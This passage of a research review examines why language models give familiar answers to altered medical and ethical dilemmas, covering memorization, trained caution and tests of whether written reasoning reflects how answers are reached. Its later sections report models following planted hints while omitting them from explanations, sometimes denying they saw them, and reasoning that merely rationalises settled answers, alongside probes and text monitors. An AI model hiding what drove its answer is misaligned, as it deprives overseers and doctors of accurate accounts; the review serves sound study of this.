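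The link between repetition and memorization is the most widely confirmed result in the field, according to the review of earlier work in *FictionalQA* (2025). The review adds that larger models memorize more text and need fewer repetitions to do so. Making models bigger therefore won't by itself remove the pull of a famous case, though a bigger model may also read the case more accurately. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that can increase or decrease the pressure to memorize. At every setting, models memorized frequent sequences more strongly than rare ones.

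A model can memorize a famous dilemma even if writers seldom copy it word for word. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that near-duplicates account for most of the content that models memorize from large collections of text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers deleted passages that a model could complete and trained it again from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of them, in many cases because near-copies had survived the deletion. Hundreds of slightly different tellings of the surgeon riddle could teach a model the same ending. The completion test in *The Riddle Riddle* therefore shows that a model had learned a riddle's wording, but not how many copies were in its training data.

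### Comparing accuracy with counts

Researchers can count how often something appears in training text when a developer has published that text. A 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues linked a model's accuracy on trivia questions to the number of relevant documents in its training data. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) cites that study and reports a similar analysis for medical abbreviations. The researchers used a language model to check samples of the documents for the right sense, because an abbreviation such as "CA" can mean cancer or California.

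The resulting counts correlated with accuracy at 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model. One collection of hospital notes used "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) 10,766 times, but only about 12 documents in Dolma, a large open training collection, used it in that sense. Every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the abbreviation wrong.

The same study examined 12 disputed medical claims, including the claim that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer. Of the Dolma documents that took a side on fluoride, 61% supported the claim, and none of the three models with public training data rejected it. The share of documents supporting a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number of such documents did. Twelve claims are too few to establish a general rule. But if the pattern holds, a dilemma that writers always settle the same way should pull models towards the familiar answer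 more strongly than an equally famous dilemma on which writers disagree, such as the trolley problem.

These correlations don't show whether frequency causes the differences in accuracy. Chan, Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the frequencies in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (November 2026). They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models, and Brazil appears 67.3 million times, so a model that favors the more familiar name will choose France.

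The researchers first trained small models from scratch. Early in training, these models tended to pick the country name they had seen more often. Later they picked by position in the question, and then, given enough examples, they learned to compare the countries' areas. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the preference for familiar names became much weaker and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is causal evidence, although choosing more documents about obscure countries also changes the topics a model reads about.

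The full-size OLMo-2 models went through the same phases in the same order. At the largest model's earliest checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Only the two largest of the four models eventually learned to compare countries by area. The small models trained from scratch kept some of the bias to the end of training, even after they had learned the method.

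Frequency therefore seems to lose most of its influence once a model has learned how to do the task. This fits the account of McCoy and colleagues, in which the probability of an answer matters most when the model is unsure what the input calls for. A strong model's errors would then depend on both frequency and how well it has learned the task, so nobody could predict them from frequency alone.

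### Evidence that models learn procedures

The strongest evidence that models don't simply recall answers comes from tracing answers back to training documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of five million documents had influenced two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. Removing a document and retraining the model would take far too long, so they approximated mathematically how its removal would change the answer's probability. They then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

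| Type of question | Answer found, smaller model | Answer found, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed a method instead. Documents explaining how to calculate the slope of a line were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different.

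The models already solved these easy problems at least 80% of the time. The five million documents were a small sample of the training data, and the analysis didn't cover later training. Ruis and colleagues also accept that a model may retrieve an answer when its training data repeats that answer often enough. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) adds some support, since training on the output of simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills. But it uses "procedural" in a different sense and doesn't trace a model's answers to documents. No similar study seems to have traced ethical or diagnostic answers.

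A model that has learned procedures can still show the Einstellung effect. Luchins's students had learned a formula rather than an answer, and many still failed the problem it didn't fit. Similarly, a model may have learned from many documents how to handle parents who refuse a transfusion (establish the urgency, weigh the parents' wishes against the child's interests, go to court if necessary) and then apply that routine to parents who have agreed to one. The work of Ruis and colleagues is evidence against the idea that models only look up answers, but not against a frequency effect, because routines can also be common in training data, as the ciphers show.

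Retelling a case in a new setting should prevent the error if the model is recalling a particular text, but not if it is applying a familiar routine and the case still looks like a refusal. Models did better on puzzles moved to new settings, which suggests that recalling the wording caused at least some of their errors on the original puzzles.

### Cautions learned in later training

A model may also recite a standard ethical caution because its developer rewarded such answers after pretraining. The mathematics shows why the two causes are easy to confuse. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of a common form of preference training, which implies that for two possible answers, A and B:

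odds of A to B after training = odds before training × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

The number β sets how far training can move the model from its starting point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pretraining alone would favor the correct answer to an altered dilemma by 10 to 1 over a standard caution. If the reward multiplies the odds of the caution by 50, the caution is favored by 5 to 1. An observer would see the same wrong answer that a frequency effect produces. Under the formula, even a small difference in reward can have a large effect when β is high.

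Dierking and colleagues then trained three models to favor one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. The favored side soon became the default, even on topics that the training had not covered. The models also became worse at adopting the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Answers to altered dilemmas show a similar pattern, in which a strong default accompanies a failure to register details of the case. But an instruction to adopt a value is different from a fact about a patient, and the experiments trained models on one value at a time, whereas commercial models receive mixed training.

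Some models have a general preference for doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend could end the suffering of a badly injured deer. The models had to say whether to tell the friend to go ahead in one version, and whether to stop a friend who was about to do it in the other. Answering no both times means choosing inaction whatever happens to the deer. The models answered no to both versions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers had selected dilemmas that were likely to produce this behavior, so the rates would be lower in a random set. They also didn't establish whether the preference came from pretraining or later training.

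Trained caution explains some of the errors in altered cases better than others. It could well explain why models kept discussing confidentiality after the patient had already disclosed the information. It is less convincing for the transfusion case, where the familiar answer is to override the parents. A preference for inaction would push a model away from that answer, although developers might have rewarded answers that protect children. Trained caution can't plausibly explain the cipher errors, since no developer has a reason to prefer "changed" to "chanted".

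The two explanations also overlap, because later training creates a frequency effect of its own if developers' example answers keep repeating the same warning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that whether a model memorized a passage during later training depended on how much of the passage recurred elsewhere in the data for that stage. Some open models are available in versions from before and after this stage, and giving both versions the altered dilemmas would show whether the error appears before later training or only after it.

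### The missing count

Soffer and colleagues explained their results by saying that models had seen these examples many times. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have published a count of how often the transfusion dilemma, the disclosure dilemma or the other tested medical dilemmas occur in training text.

Related studies do not count how often material is repeated in training data. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) rewrote posts from a Reddit forum and kept only the 7.2% that a model never recognized as coming from there. This reduces the chance that models had memorized the forum's verdicts, but does not measure memorization. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examines the internal activity of a small model as it processes the trolley and Heinz dilemmas. It found that phrases in the dilemmas activated parts of the network associated with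 unrelated subjects. It suggests that those phrases are more common outside ethics, but notes that this is untested. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal leave for future work the question of whether training data can reveal when a model is memorizing a diagnosis.

A count would be feasible for open collections of text, since Jia and colleagues used an existing search tool, Infini-gram, to count diseases and symptoms. It would have to include retellings in different words, which a search for exact phrases would miss. It should also record whether the parents refuse and the doctors override them, the parents refuse and the doctors comply, or the parents consent. Cases where the parents consent are routine in hospitals but probably rare in discussions of ethics, because they leave ethicists with little to discuss.

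A count of how often each version of a dilemma appears would cover only public text, and some of the models that Soffer and colleagues tested have undisclosed training data. The count could still show whether the usual transfusion case outnumbers the altered one by ten to one or by ten thousand to one, and whether models make fewer errors on less common dilemmas. For now, the evidence for a frequency effect in these dilemmas is indirect and comes from experiments with ciphers, riddles and the sizes of countries.

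## How can a familiar-pattern error be told apart from other errors?

When a model recommends overriding parents who have already agreed to a transfusion, the most obvious explanation is that it is answering the famous dilemma instead. But it could also have missed the sentence about consent or taken it for a typing mistake. In other altered cases, the model may lack medical knowledge, or the answer key may be wrong. A researcher has to rule out these explanations before attributing an error to familiarity.

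### Checks for the other explanations

| Other explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Ask about the fact alone | It gets the fact wrong |
| The model overlooked a detail | Ask it to restate the detail | It can't do so |
| The model assumed that the user made a slip | State that the wording is intended | The error disappears |
| The altered problem is harder | Test people, and make the same change in an unfamiliar story | Accuracy falls just as much for people and in the unfamiliar story |
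| The familiar answer is still the most probable | Compute the probability from the facts | The familiar answer comes out ahead |

An experimenter could check for missing knowledge in the case of the patient without a brain by asking whether such a person can have a brain bleed. For the transfusion case, the experimenter could ask what the parents decided. Both questions belong in a separate conversation, because asking them first would point the model to the fact it might have missed.

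A correct reply about the parents shows only that the model can read the sentence about them, which it may still have overlooked when answering the longer question. A reply that the parents refused is a misreading of the case, but the familiar pattern may also have caused that misreading, since the parents refuse in nearly every published version.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models assume that the user made a mistake. The study gave 23 models 158 elementary problems, both in their usual form and with a subtle change. Scores on the changed problems were often more than 50% lower. The researchers then told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the wording literally. Scores on the changed problems rose somewhat, but most of the drop remained, and scores on the original problems generally fell. Models therefore probably make some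 of these errors, but not most, because they assume the user made a mistake. Even the improvement is hard to interpret, since the instruction may simply have made the models read more carefully.

An alteration can also make a problem harder for everyone, as "none of the other answers" does. The simplest check is to test people. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. People are an imperfect comparison, however, because some tasks are easy for them and hard for models. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, every model except o1 usually miscounted how often a letter appeared in a paragraph. An experimenter should therefore also make the same change in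 an unfamiliar story.

Finally, the familiar answer may be correct. If the usual diagnosis is common enough, it can still be more probable under Bayes' rule than a rarer one that fits the changed finding better, and then the answer key is wrong. But no base rate can justify the familiar answer when a stated fact makes it impossible, as with the patient who has no brain.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a broader version of this defense, that a model can reasonably expect a trick because riddles on the internet nearly always contain one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the riddle they were given needed a trick.

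### Four versions of the same case

An altered transfusion case combines a famous story with an unexpected fact. To separate their effects, an experimenter can write four versions. Two use the famous story, one with the usual refusal and one with consent. The other two use a story that the model is unlikely to know, such as one in which a child needs body cooling after a cardiac arrest and the parents follow an invented religion that forbids it. The parents refuse in one version and consent in the other.

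Suppose that a model has the following accuracy over many such sets (the numbers are invented):

| | Standard facts | Altered facts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar story | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Unfamiliar story | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

Changing the fact costs 10 points even in the unfamiliar story, so familiarity can't be responsible for that part of the drop. The other 25 points are attributable to familiarity:

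(95 − 60) − (90 − 80) = 25

Rearranging the same numbers shows what those 25 points consist of:

(95 − 90) + (80 − 60) = 5 + 20

Familiarity raises accuracy by 5 points on the standard cases and lowers it by 20 points on the altered ones. Only the 20-point loss reflects errors that familiarity causes. A model that had memorized the standard answers but read every altered case carefully would gain the 5 points without losing any on the altered cases. Its accuracy would still drop more from the standard case to the altered one in the familiar story than in an unfamiliar story, even though familiarity caused none of its errors.

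The calculation assumes that the change is equally difficult in both stories. If the sentence about consent is easier to miss in the transfusion case, some of the 25 points come from the wording. The calculation also assumes that the second story is unfamiliar. A model might treat the cooling case as another religious refusal and apply the same routine, which would lower its score there too and make 25 points an underestimate.

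Subtracting percentages treats a one-point drop as equally large at every level of accuracy. An alternative is to compare the odds of a correct answer, which fall from 19:1 to 1.5:1 in the familiar story, a factor of about 12.7, and from 9:1 to 4:1 in the unfamiliar story, a factor of 2.25. Both methods lead to the same conclusion here, but they can disagree when scores are close to 100%. For example, a fall from 98% to 93% is smaller in points than a fall from 70% to 60%, but it reduces the odds by a larger factor.

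The experiment also needs enough cases. With 100 independent cases in each of the four cells, the 95% margin of error on the 25-point effect is about 14 points. With 30 per cell, it is about 26 points, so chance could explain the whole effect. Matching the cases usually narrows the margin, but repeating the same 30 cases many times is no substitute for adding new ones.

### From base-9 addition to altered puzzles

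Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, provided the early template for such designs. They changed a rule in each of 11 kinds of task while keeping the general procedure the same. For example, models had to add numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100, or judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The four models, including GPT-4, scored above chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently did worse than on the usual ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

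Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the new rules. In the arithmetic task, they asked which number follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 10 follows 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the main tasks, so it hadn't simply missed the instruction. Showing it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Wu and colleagues could not fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because the unfamiliar version of a task may also be harder. For example, addition in base 11 involves an extra digit, and a model may need two steps to find a note in a melody moved to a different key. They point out that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

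*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reduces this problem by making the altered puzzles easier than the originals. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and the question is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, but showing this takes a proof. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon, which leaves them all the same color. A third version keeps this easy logic but replaces the chameleons with soccer fans who switch teams.

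The table shows accuracy for some of the nine models on 64 such sets:

| Model | Original puzzle | Altered, usual setting | Altered, new setting | Gain from new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% | 19 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% | 11 points |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% | 9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% | 6 points |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% | 5 points |

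The results for o3 show why the new setting is useful. Its accuracy didn't fall when the researchers altered the puzzles, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown no problem. But the altered puzzles were much easier, and o3 scored five points higher on them when the new setting replaced the familiar one. That is only about three puzzles, so the result for o3 alone is weak. All nine models did better with the new setting, which is more convincing, although they all received the same 64 sets.

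This design fills three of the four cells, leaving out the original puzzles in a new setting. Language models wrote the first drafts of the new versions, and the new wording may simply have been clearer. If rewriting also made the original puzzles easier, part of the gain would come from something other than removing the familiar text.

Fascendini and colleagues (2026) added a human comparison and measured how well each model had memorized each riddle, but they didn't move the riddles to new settings. No published study of ethical or clinical cases appears to have tested both familiar and unfamiliar stories, each with and without a change to a decisive fact. *MedEinst* changes a decisive finding but doesn't compare familiar with unfamiliar stories. Kilov and colleagues compared published dilemmas with new ones but didn't change a decisive fact in either.

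### What the pattern of errors can add

If a familiar case misleads a model, the model should give the familiar answer more often than other wrong answers. When GPT-5 got an altered case wrong in *MedEinst* after diagnosing the standard case correctly, it gave the standard case's diagnosis about 73% of the time. In the larger set of 97 altered puzzles, o1 gave 39 wrong answers, and 22 of them came with a nearly exact copy of the original puzzle's solution.

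A wrong answer that matches the familiar one can be a misleading sign, because the familiar answer usually fits every fact except the changed one. Anyone who overlooks the change is likely to choose it, even if they have never seen the standard case. A better test is whether errors cluster on that answer more strongly in the familiar story than in the unfamiliar one. The category of error also has to be specific. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles involved looking for a trick, but a model may have invented a new trick instead of recalling the original one.

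Errors should also become more common as the standard case becomes more frequent in the training text. Medical researchers call this a dose-response relationship, and it is harder to explain away than a difference between two groups. Wu and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic. All their models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11. Similarity to the usual task can't explain this result, because 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. However, they assumed that bases 8 and 16 were more common and didn't count how often each base appeared.

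Even an accurate count can be misleading, because frequently published cases may differ from others in more than their frequency. The effect of familiarity may also level off. Once a model has thoroughly memorized a dilemma, another thousand copies may make little difference, so a study of only famous dilemmas might find no relationship with frequency. The most convincing test is to change the frequencies in the training data and retrain the model, as Chan and colleagues did with the names of countries. Retraining a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive, but researchers could run this test on small open models.

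Errors that persist over repeated runs are unlikely to be random slips but, as with mARC-QA, they could just as well come from a false belief. A familiar pattern can also cause errors that appear in only some runs. If the familiar answer is twice as likely as the correct one, a model that samples from those probabilities will still be right a third of the time. Repeated runs therefore help to measure how strong a tendency is, but are little help in identifying its cause.

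### Are imitation and reasoning opposites?

These tests can establish that familiarity caused an error. Researchers disagree about whether such errors show that a model wasn't reasoning at all.

In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues described what they call the facsimile problem, which is that a model can convincingly imitate moral reasoning without responding to the moral reasons in a case. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Haas and colleagues argue that competence matters in practice because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

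Google researchers propose testing models on new cases in which imitation would lead to the wrong answer. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one example, in which a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case superficially resembles incest, but its ethical implications are different. A model that condemned it as incest would be responding to the resemblance. The example is now public, so later models may learn the right answer to it from news reports.

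Haas and colleagues also want tests to vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, protecting a surprise party may make it acceptable to lie to a spouse, but the day of the week should make no difference. Joshua May, the co-author interviewed by UAB Reporter, does not think current models have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

The other view is that reasoning is itself a pattern that a model learns and can apply more or less widely. Wu and colleagues argue that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. Models that were better at the usual tasks also tended to be better at the changed ones, which suggests that some of their skill carried over. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) supports this view for logic puzzles. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini memorized many of the puzzles they were trained on, but their reasoning also improved,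 and it improved more as they memorized more puzzles.

The two views interpret the same results differently. Suppose a model fails the altered transfusion case but handles consent correctly in ten unfamiliar stories. Someone who sees a difference in kind could take the failure as a sign that the model never treated consent as a reason, and that its successes came from other patterns. Someone who thinks in terms of range would say the model can use information about consent except when the case closely resembles a famous dilemma.

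The second description is more useful because it predicts where the next failure will occur. It also applies to people and models in the same way. Many of Luchins's students failed the extinction problem, which required subtracting one number from another. Their failure doesn't show that they couldn't subtract, because familiarity with a longer formula had got in the way.

If a researcher can declare any failure "out of range" after the fact, no result could count against the claim that a model reasons. The researcher therefore has to say in advance which cases the model should handle, which is difficult when the developer hasn't published the training data. For those who think reasoning differs in kind from matching patterns, no number of correct answers would be conclusive, because each might match a pattern that nobody has thought of. They would need evidence about how the model reached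 its answers.

In the 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar describes a test that measures range more directly. Lazar and colleagues took 100 statements about outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between these versions and unrelated alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should choose the more desirable versions of a statement more often. The best models scored 70% to 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model without post-training. They were more coherent on subjects close to those that post-training covers. Lazar suspects that a model's trained character doesn't extend far beyond those subjects, but hasn't yet tested this explanation.

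### Judging more than the verdict

Both sides have reason to look beyond a model's final answer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Researchers examined the models' verdicts in all but one paper, but they asked for justifications in only 33 and tested whether models could recognize or weigh the morally relevant features of a case in 23. They tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information in only three. In 52 papers, they compared verdicts with a reference answer, although reasonable people often disagree about moral dilemmas.

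Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should also assess the quality of a model's reasoning, whether its verdict is reasonable, and whether it is consistent across cases. Tests could then include dilemmas without an agreed answer, and could reveal when a model reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. On the altered chameleon puzzle, for example, o1 correctly answered yes, but its argument misapplied the proof from the original puzzle, an error that a test scoring only the verdict would have missed.

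*MOREBENCH* (2025) puts this approach into practice with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 scoring criteria written by experts, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. The group concludes that models have learned what defensible moral conclusions sound like without learning the processes that lead people to them.

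Lazar's own later essay is much more optimistic. Lazar notes that *MOREBENCH* has no human scores, so nobody knows whether the best models' overall scores of about 60% to 70% are poor. Lazar and a colleague therefore gave models the same instructions as the human experts and asked them to write the scoring criteria. The models reached up to 89% by the benchmark's own scoring method. Their answers to the scenarios also scored higher after the researchers removed ambiguities from the human-written criteria.

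This is good evidence that the original scores understated what models could do. It is weaker evidence that the models were reasoning independently of familiar material, because the scenarios came from existing collections. Listing relevant considerations on request is also easier than noticing them unprompted.

In another experiment, Lazar's group generated 1,000 new cases and added distracting material. The models picked out much the same morally relevant features with and without the distractions. This suggests that irrelevant detail is less of a problem than it seemed in the group's earlier study of 12 new cases. However, each model's answers were compared only with its own answers to the cases without distractions, so a model that consistently missed the same feature would still appear stable.

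Scoring a model's reasons doesn't remove the problem of familiarity, because textbooks publish the usual arguments alongside the usual conclusions, and a model could recite both. For an altered case, the most informative criterion is therefore whether the stated reasons use the changed fact. An answer that recommends the transfusion because the parents have agreed meets this criterion, but one that recommends it because the child's life outweighs the parents' religious objections does not, even though the child gets the same treatment.

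## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Checking whether a model's stated reasons use the changed fact is a good test only if those reasons helped produce the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct even if it did not cause the answer.

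A chain of thought can mislead if the model reached its answer before writing the first step, so that the steps only justify it. It can also mislead if the model reaches the right answer through steps it never writes down. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that corrected a mistake internally but left it in the written reasoning.

The written reasoning can still affect the answer. Researchers test whether it did in a particular case by changing the question, the written steps or the model's internal activity.

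### Planting a hint

Researchers test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts, found that cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them.

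Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* on 100 MedQA questions with three leading models from 2025. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Followed a wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

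Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who says which answer is correct may have the answer key. The bigger problem is leaving the hint out of the explanation, because a doctor reading it would see medical arguments for option B and no sign that the model chose B because of the hint. Claude often mentioned the hint but followed it about as often as the other models did.

The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini may overstate how often the models fail to mention the hint. Both models reason before they reply, in text that users can't fully see, and they may have mentioned it there. Afolabi and colleagues also searched the explanations for set phrases, which could miss a subtle acknowledgment.

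A subtler cue, making option B the right answer in all three worked examples, had almost no effect. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of the test questions. Other results on reasoning models are mixed. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary models, although the study tested only one kind of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they had not seen it.

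A famous dilemma works somewhat like a hint, because it points to an answer. But researchers can't delete it from the prompt as they can a hint, because its influence comes from training. The hint experiments suggest that a model could follow the famous dilemma without mentioning it. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the dilemma is therefore only weak evidence that the dilemma had no influence.

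### Removing the evidence a model cites

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by altering it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

Recent medical studies remove parts of the question instead. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five steps, each with a supporting quotation from the case. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time in the case and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that the models wrote many of the steps to justify an answer they had already reached.

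A model may use a step in its reasoning and still give the same answer when that step is removed. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. A doctor who had used all of these findings might well make the same diagnosis without the silver hair. The test shows only whether a finding was necessary for the answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

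They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but GPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers to correct. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models because the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions with six models, including GPT-4o mini and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. Correct answers changed 21.2% of the time and wrong answers 39.8%. Answers that a model gave more consistently also changed less often. Bolla and colleagues conclude that correct and consistent answers can come from shortcuts.

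A simpler explanation is that an unstable model's answers change no matter what the researchers remove. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate model, gave the same answer in only 73% of identical runs. The researchers' score doesn't subtract these random changes, so it can make an unstable model look faithful. In their printed example, two of the three concepts counted as necessary were the model's own conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

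The study also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. A single model's explanations of the same question overlapped by only about 3% to 14% from one run to the next, so much of the difference in cited concepts may come from how models name and select them rather than from invented reasons.

Changing a cited fact is more informative than deleting it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a test that changes whatever was presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. Suppose a model's written reasoning is that doctors can give a transfusion because the parents have agreed. A researcher could change the case so that the parents refuse, and see whether the new answer addresses the refusal. If the answer is still that doctors can give the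 transfusion because the parents have agreed, the stated reason can't explain the advice.

### Asking for the answer early

If a model has settled on its answer early, a researcher should be able to get that answer before the reasoning ends. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this with two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought:

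- **Forced answer.** The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an option immediately.
- **Probe.** A small program, trained on the model's internal activity, predicted which option the model would eventually choose.
- **Text monitor.** Another language model read the unfinished reasoning and named the option it had settled on, or said that it hadn't settled on one.

On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the forced answers and the probe were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. The model's answer was effectively settled while its written reasoning still read like deliberation. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

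Boppana and colleagues compared how much the probe and the monitor improved as the text got longer. A difference near zero means the text kept pace with the model's internal activity. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text kept pace less well than DeepSeek-R1's, even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

One MMLU question was about the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the model's text initially favored an answer that was right for Python 2. The text then noted that the question specified Python 3, and both the text's answer and the probe's prediction changed, which is the kind of correction that an altered ethical or clinical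 case requires.

In 215 of 522 replies to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer never fell below 90%. The model changed direction less than half as often per step in those replies as in the others. Phrases that suggest second thoughts therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty more often than not, although they didn't reliably appear when the probe's prediction shifted.

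A model may have an answer early because it memorized the answer or because it worked it out without writing anything. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) examines both possibilities in math questions that models sometimes solved with no written reasoning. To tell them apart, the researchers used altered versions of the questions, much like those in the tests of riddles and dilemmas.

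Written reasoning can also help models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning let them answer simple factual questions they otherwise got wrong. When the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong. The two sets of results are compatible if the text matters most when the answer isn't available at the start. For a famous dilemma or a typical heart attack, the familiar answer is probably available immediately, so a long and sensible explanation is especially weak evidence of how the model reached it.

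### How diagnostic reasoning fails

Chen and colleagues examined the chains of thought behind errors in *MedEinst*, their set of paired diagnostic cases. They sorted the failures of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three types and give the shares for GPT-5 in their text. The last column illustrates each type with the young smoker whose history of a blood clot should have changed the diagnosis from a collapsed lung to a pulmonary embolism.

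| Type of failure | Share of GPT-5's errors | What the reasoning might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness: never mentions the decisive finding | 35% | Discusses the chest pain but not the clot |
| Underthinking: mentions it but doesn't follow it through | 43% | Lists the clot, then diagnoses a collapsed lung |
| Overthinking: explains it away | 22% | Invents a reason why the clot fits a collapsed lung |

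The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases that mention the finding, but they are almost certainly shares of all the errors, because the three figures add up to 100%.

GPT-5 classified the errors, including its own. Human experts checked a subset, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This supports the labels as descriptions of the written reasoning, but doesn't show that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that in cases of blindness, strong expectations filter out the finding before the model can consider it. The model may instead have registered the finding, given it too little weight and left it out of the explanation.

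The breakdown is still useful in practice. In about 65% of GPT-5's errors, the written reasoning included the decisive finding, so reminding the model to list every finding would not be enough to prevent them. A doctor might notice that the model had disregarded the clot if its explanation mentioned it, but would get no such warning from an explanation that omitted it.

### When the moral argument doesn't match the choice

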